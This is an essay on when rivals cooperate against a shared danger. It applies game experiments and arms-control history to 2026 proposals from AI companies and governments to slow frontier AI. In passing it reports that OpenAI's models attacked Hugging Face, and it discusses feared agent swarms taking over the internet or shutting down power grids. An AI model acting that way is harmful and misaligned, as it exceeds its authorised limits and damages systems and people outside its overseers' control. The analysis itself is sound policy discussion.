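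A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each student could expect to keep €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying was therefore clearly better for the group only at the highest risk:

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

In the shared-danger game, a greater danger increased cooperation, but half of the groups still failed when the danger was almost certain and the solution was affordable. A higher risk had no clear effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, perhaps because it threatened only the player who took it, or because the players were competing for a lead. Companies deciding whether to slow down face a mixture of the two games. They share the danger, but each can gain by letting the others slow down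 first.

### Which threat a state fears more

In the 1980s, the political scientist Stephen Walt applied a similar idea to alliances between states. According to his balance-of-threat theory, states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most, which is not always the strongest one. They judge a threat by a state's overall power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. After the Second World War, most of Western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union. The United States was stronger, but the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more hostile.

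If the theory also applies to threats that are not states, the United States and China would cooperate against dangerous AI once each feared the AI more than it feared the other. AI agents can attack over the internet, so distance offers no protection, but people disagree about how powerful AI will become and whether it will have hostile aims. China's power and intentions are more familiar to American officials. A speaker who makes China seem more threatening therefore lowers dangerous AI in their ranking of threats.

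At a 1985 summit, US President Ronald Reagan asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would, according to SPSP. Rivals would find it harder to unite against AI, because they are building it themselves and each expects to profit from it.

### Four conditions for cooperation

These theories, the experiments and the history of arms control suggest four conditions under which rivals are likely to cooperate against a danger:

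1. **Both see the danger as common.** A government that thinks only its rival would suffer has no reason to help.
2. **Neither can remove the danger, or escape it, alone.** Otherwise each may leave the work to the other or protect only itself.
3. **Each can check whether the other complies.** The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that it left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.
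4. **Neither expects the agreement to make its inferiority permanent.** In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international inspection system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop developing its own bomb first, and it refused.

Rivals can cooperate somewhat even when only a few of these conditions hold. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, which required very little trust because it didn't limit either side's weapons.

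### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

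By the end of July, 1,171 people had signed the statement, and Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy, later counted more than 1,300 signers across all the US frontier companies. Unlike the employees who asked Google and OpenAI to resist the Defense Department, some of these signers help run their companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. In the safeguards example, such common knowledge raises *q*.

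The signers asked only for the ability to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of them did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was about what the world might need "at some point in the future". Signing did not require any company to change its plans.

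### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

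Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
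2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step is meant to satisfy the third condition, that rivals can check on each other. Anthropic promised to take it regardless of what its competitors did, and offered outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and outside evaluators cannot. Still, the evaluators' reports could help if competitors are holding back only as long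 as everyone else does. If a report showed that one company had broken its promise, the others would no longer have to keep theirs, and fear of that might deter the company from breaking it.

Under the third step, Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows, because he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026). He thinks that widening the democracies' lead in the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

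### What Amodei's competitors said and did

Three of Amodei's competitors endorsed his essay within about two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the day it appeared, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that on September 15 he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

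| Leader | Position on a slowdown | What he offered along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Proposed it | Access for outside evaluators, who were at work by November |
| Altman | Agreed | A promise of the same access |
| Musk | Agreed | An earlier suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release |
| Hassabis | Agreed in outline | His own proposal for an industry standards body |
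| Zuckerberg | Saw no need for a joint one | An example of a delay that Meta had chosen for itself |

Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that Hassabis's standards body would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Later in September, all five companies signed the White House Accord, which commits them to an outside assessment of their safety controls. None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but each acted for its own reasons and on its own schedule.

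Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on limits. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before they began, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Both could be right, because antitrust law is a much greater obstacle to an agreement on speed than to safety practices each company adopts on its own.

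The companies met the first condition better than they had a year earlier, since most of their leaders now described the danger in similar terms. They also met the second, because no company could protect the internet from its competitors' agents by slowing down alone. They met the third only in part. Evaluators can confirm that a company ran its safety tests, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast AI is improving itself.

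The fourth condition might explain why the leaders reacted differently. A common speed limit would tend to keep companies in their current order, which suits those in front. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Their leaders supported the plan most concretely, while Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, did not support it. But Musk agreed even though his company was also behind. He had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

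A law would remove the need for every company to agree. In November, Amodei outlined one that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for controlling the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

### From Bessent's claim to the Shenzhen meeting

In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that talks with China about AI were possible because the United States was ahead. The fourth condition supports half of his claim, because a country that is ahead can talk without worrying that an agreement will make it permanently inferior. The country that is behind still has that worry, and Bessent's argument gives it no reason to agree to anything. China might still talk to learn about American plans or gain access to chips, or because it fears an accident.

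On September 25, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Its fact sheet describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging "views on risks and benefits" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

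The governments described the agreement in slightly different words. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, 2026). Xi's proposal is broader than the military rule Bessent described, and Trump may not have accepted it.

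| Date | Agreement or statement | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November | White House fact sheet | Any duty to accept a limit |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | A definition of an incident, and what each side must report |
| November | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | A written text, and a definition of "major" military actions |
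| November | AI to remain under human control | Xinhua's account of Xi's words | A method, and evidence that Trump agreed to a specific rule |

In 2024, by contrast, President Biden's White House published a statement that he and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but officers have no text to consult about what it forbids. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If so, it would have a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

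Neither government gave up anything that would slow its developers. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China did not accept limits on what its laboratories may train or release. An incident channel requires no such concessions. Like the hotline of 1963, it is useful to governments that distrust each other, because either could mistake an accident for an attack.

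### Whether the United States needs China's agreement

American officials usually assume that slowing AI development would require China's cooperation. The essay *America First* questions this by asserting that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If so, American companies would determine how fast frontier AI advanced, at least until a Chinese company caught up.

Amodei's own limit makes it possible to work out how far this would go. Suppose again that the American lead is 30 weeks and that Chinese developers lose a share *r* of whatever time American ones lose. A slowdown of *T* weeks then reduces the lead by *T* × (1 − *r*) weeks. Amodei wants an extra year or two:

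| American slowdown | Share of the delay that China must also suffer for the United States to stay ahead |
|---|---|
| 30 weeks | More than 0% |
| 1 year | More than 42% |
| 2 years | More than 71% |

The United States could get much of the time Amodei wants without an agreement if Chinese progress depends mostly on copying. But if Chinese developers can advance on their own, the United States could get a little over half a year, and would use up its entire lead.

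The United States would need China's cooperation for longer delays, and the four conditions do not look promising. The two governments broadly agree that AI has risks, but Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen. The New Indian Express also criticizes his claim that whoever wins AI wins, a belief that makes a pause less attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model. Restraint in that model depends on fear of catastrophe, so the op-ed suggests Amodei write less about chips and more about sharing incident data with Beijing.

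### Whether AI incidents can serve as the shared danger

The incidents of 2026 changed what rivals said to each other. Business Standard attributes the agreement among Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis partly to new evidence that existing models could behave dangerously in real computer systems. Earlier warnings had concerned future systems, and a competitor could dismiss them as speculation. Amodei also described the Hugging Face attack, which might have embarrassed only OpenAI, as a problem for every company.

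The incidents have been less persuasive to governments. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. The incidents that alarmed Americans involved American models, so a Chinese official could see them as a reason for the United States to regulate its own companies. Liao told VOA that governments still had too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that they should do this "homework" before a disaster. American and Chinese officials don't know what they would lose or how likely the loss is, whereas the students in Milinski's experiment knew both exactly.

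A serious incident would not necessarily bring the United States and China together. If AI agents from an American laboratory shut down a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders would first have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. They might believe an American denial more readily if the two governments had already exchanged reports of smaller incidents through the new channel. Without that record, the incident could look like an American attack and increase the fear that keeps both countries racing.

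### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's second step would unite American companies with others in democratic countries, and his chip controls would keep China behind while they cooperated. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. Uniting against China in this way resembles the game against an outside team that Sherif decided not to repeat. A common rival may help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work together, and fear of China might persuade Congress to let them do so despite antitrust law. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) reports a comparable effect in a model of networks. When links take a lot of resources to maintain, a common enemy that tries to disrupt the network can stabilize an efficient network that would otherwise be unstable.

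The disadvantage is that the coalition faces two dangers at once, and protecting itself from one can worsen the other. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to general AI. Chinese leaders could see a widening American lead as a sign that they were running out of time to act. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He also cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat.

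Amodei could answer that China would refuse a slowdown however politely he described it, and that democracies should do what they can in the meantime. A united group of companies would also be harder for Beijing to divide. The coalition could reduce the danger directly, because the companies that would join it make nearly all frontier models.

Whether China later joins depends partly on what it is asked to accept. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements and move on to harder ones. The third and fourth conditions suggest why the order is sensible:

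| Agreement with China | Could each side check it? | Would it preserve China's inferiority? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | Partly, by testing the other's released models | No |
| Safety tests before powerful models are released | Partly, by inspecting test results and the released models | Not much |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Not from outside the laboratories | Yes, if both slow down equally |
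| A full pause | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes |

American officials can already test many Chinese models because their developers let anyone download them, and Chinese officials can test the models that American companies sell. Neither government can see a model that a laboratory keeps for itself. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. But The New Indian Express objects that satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself.
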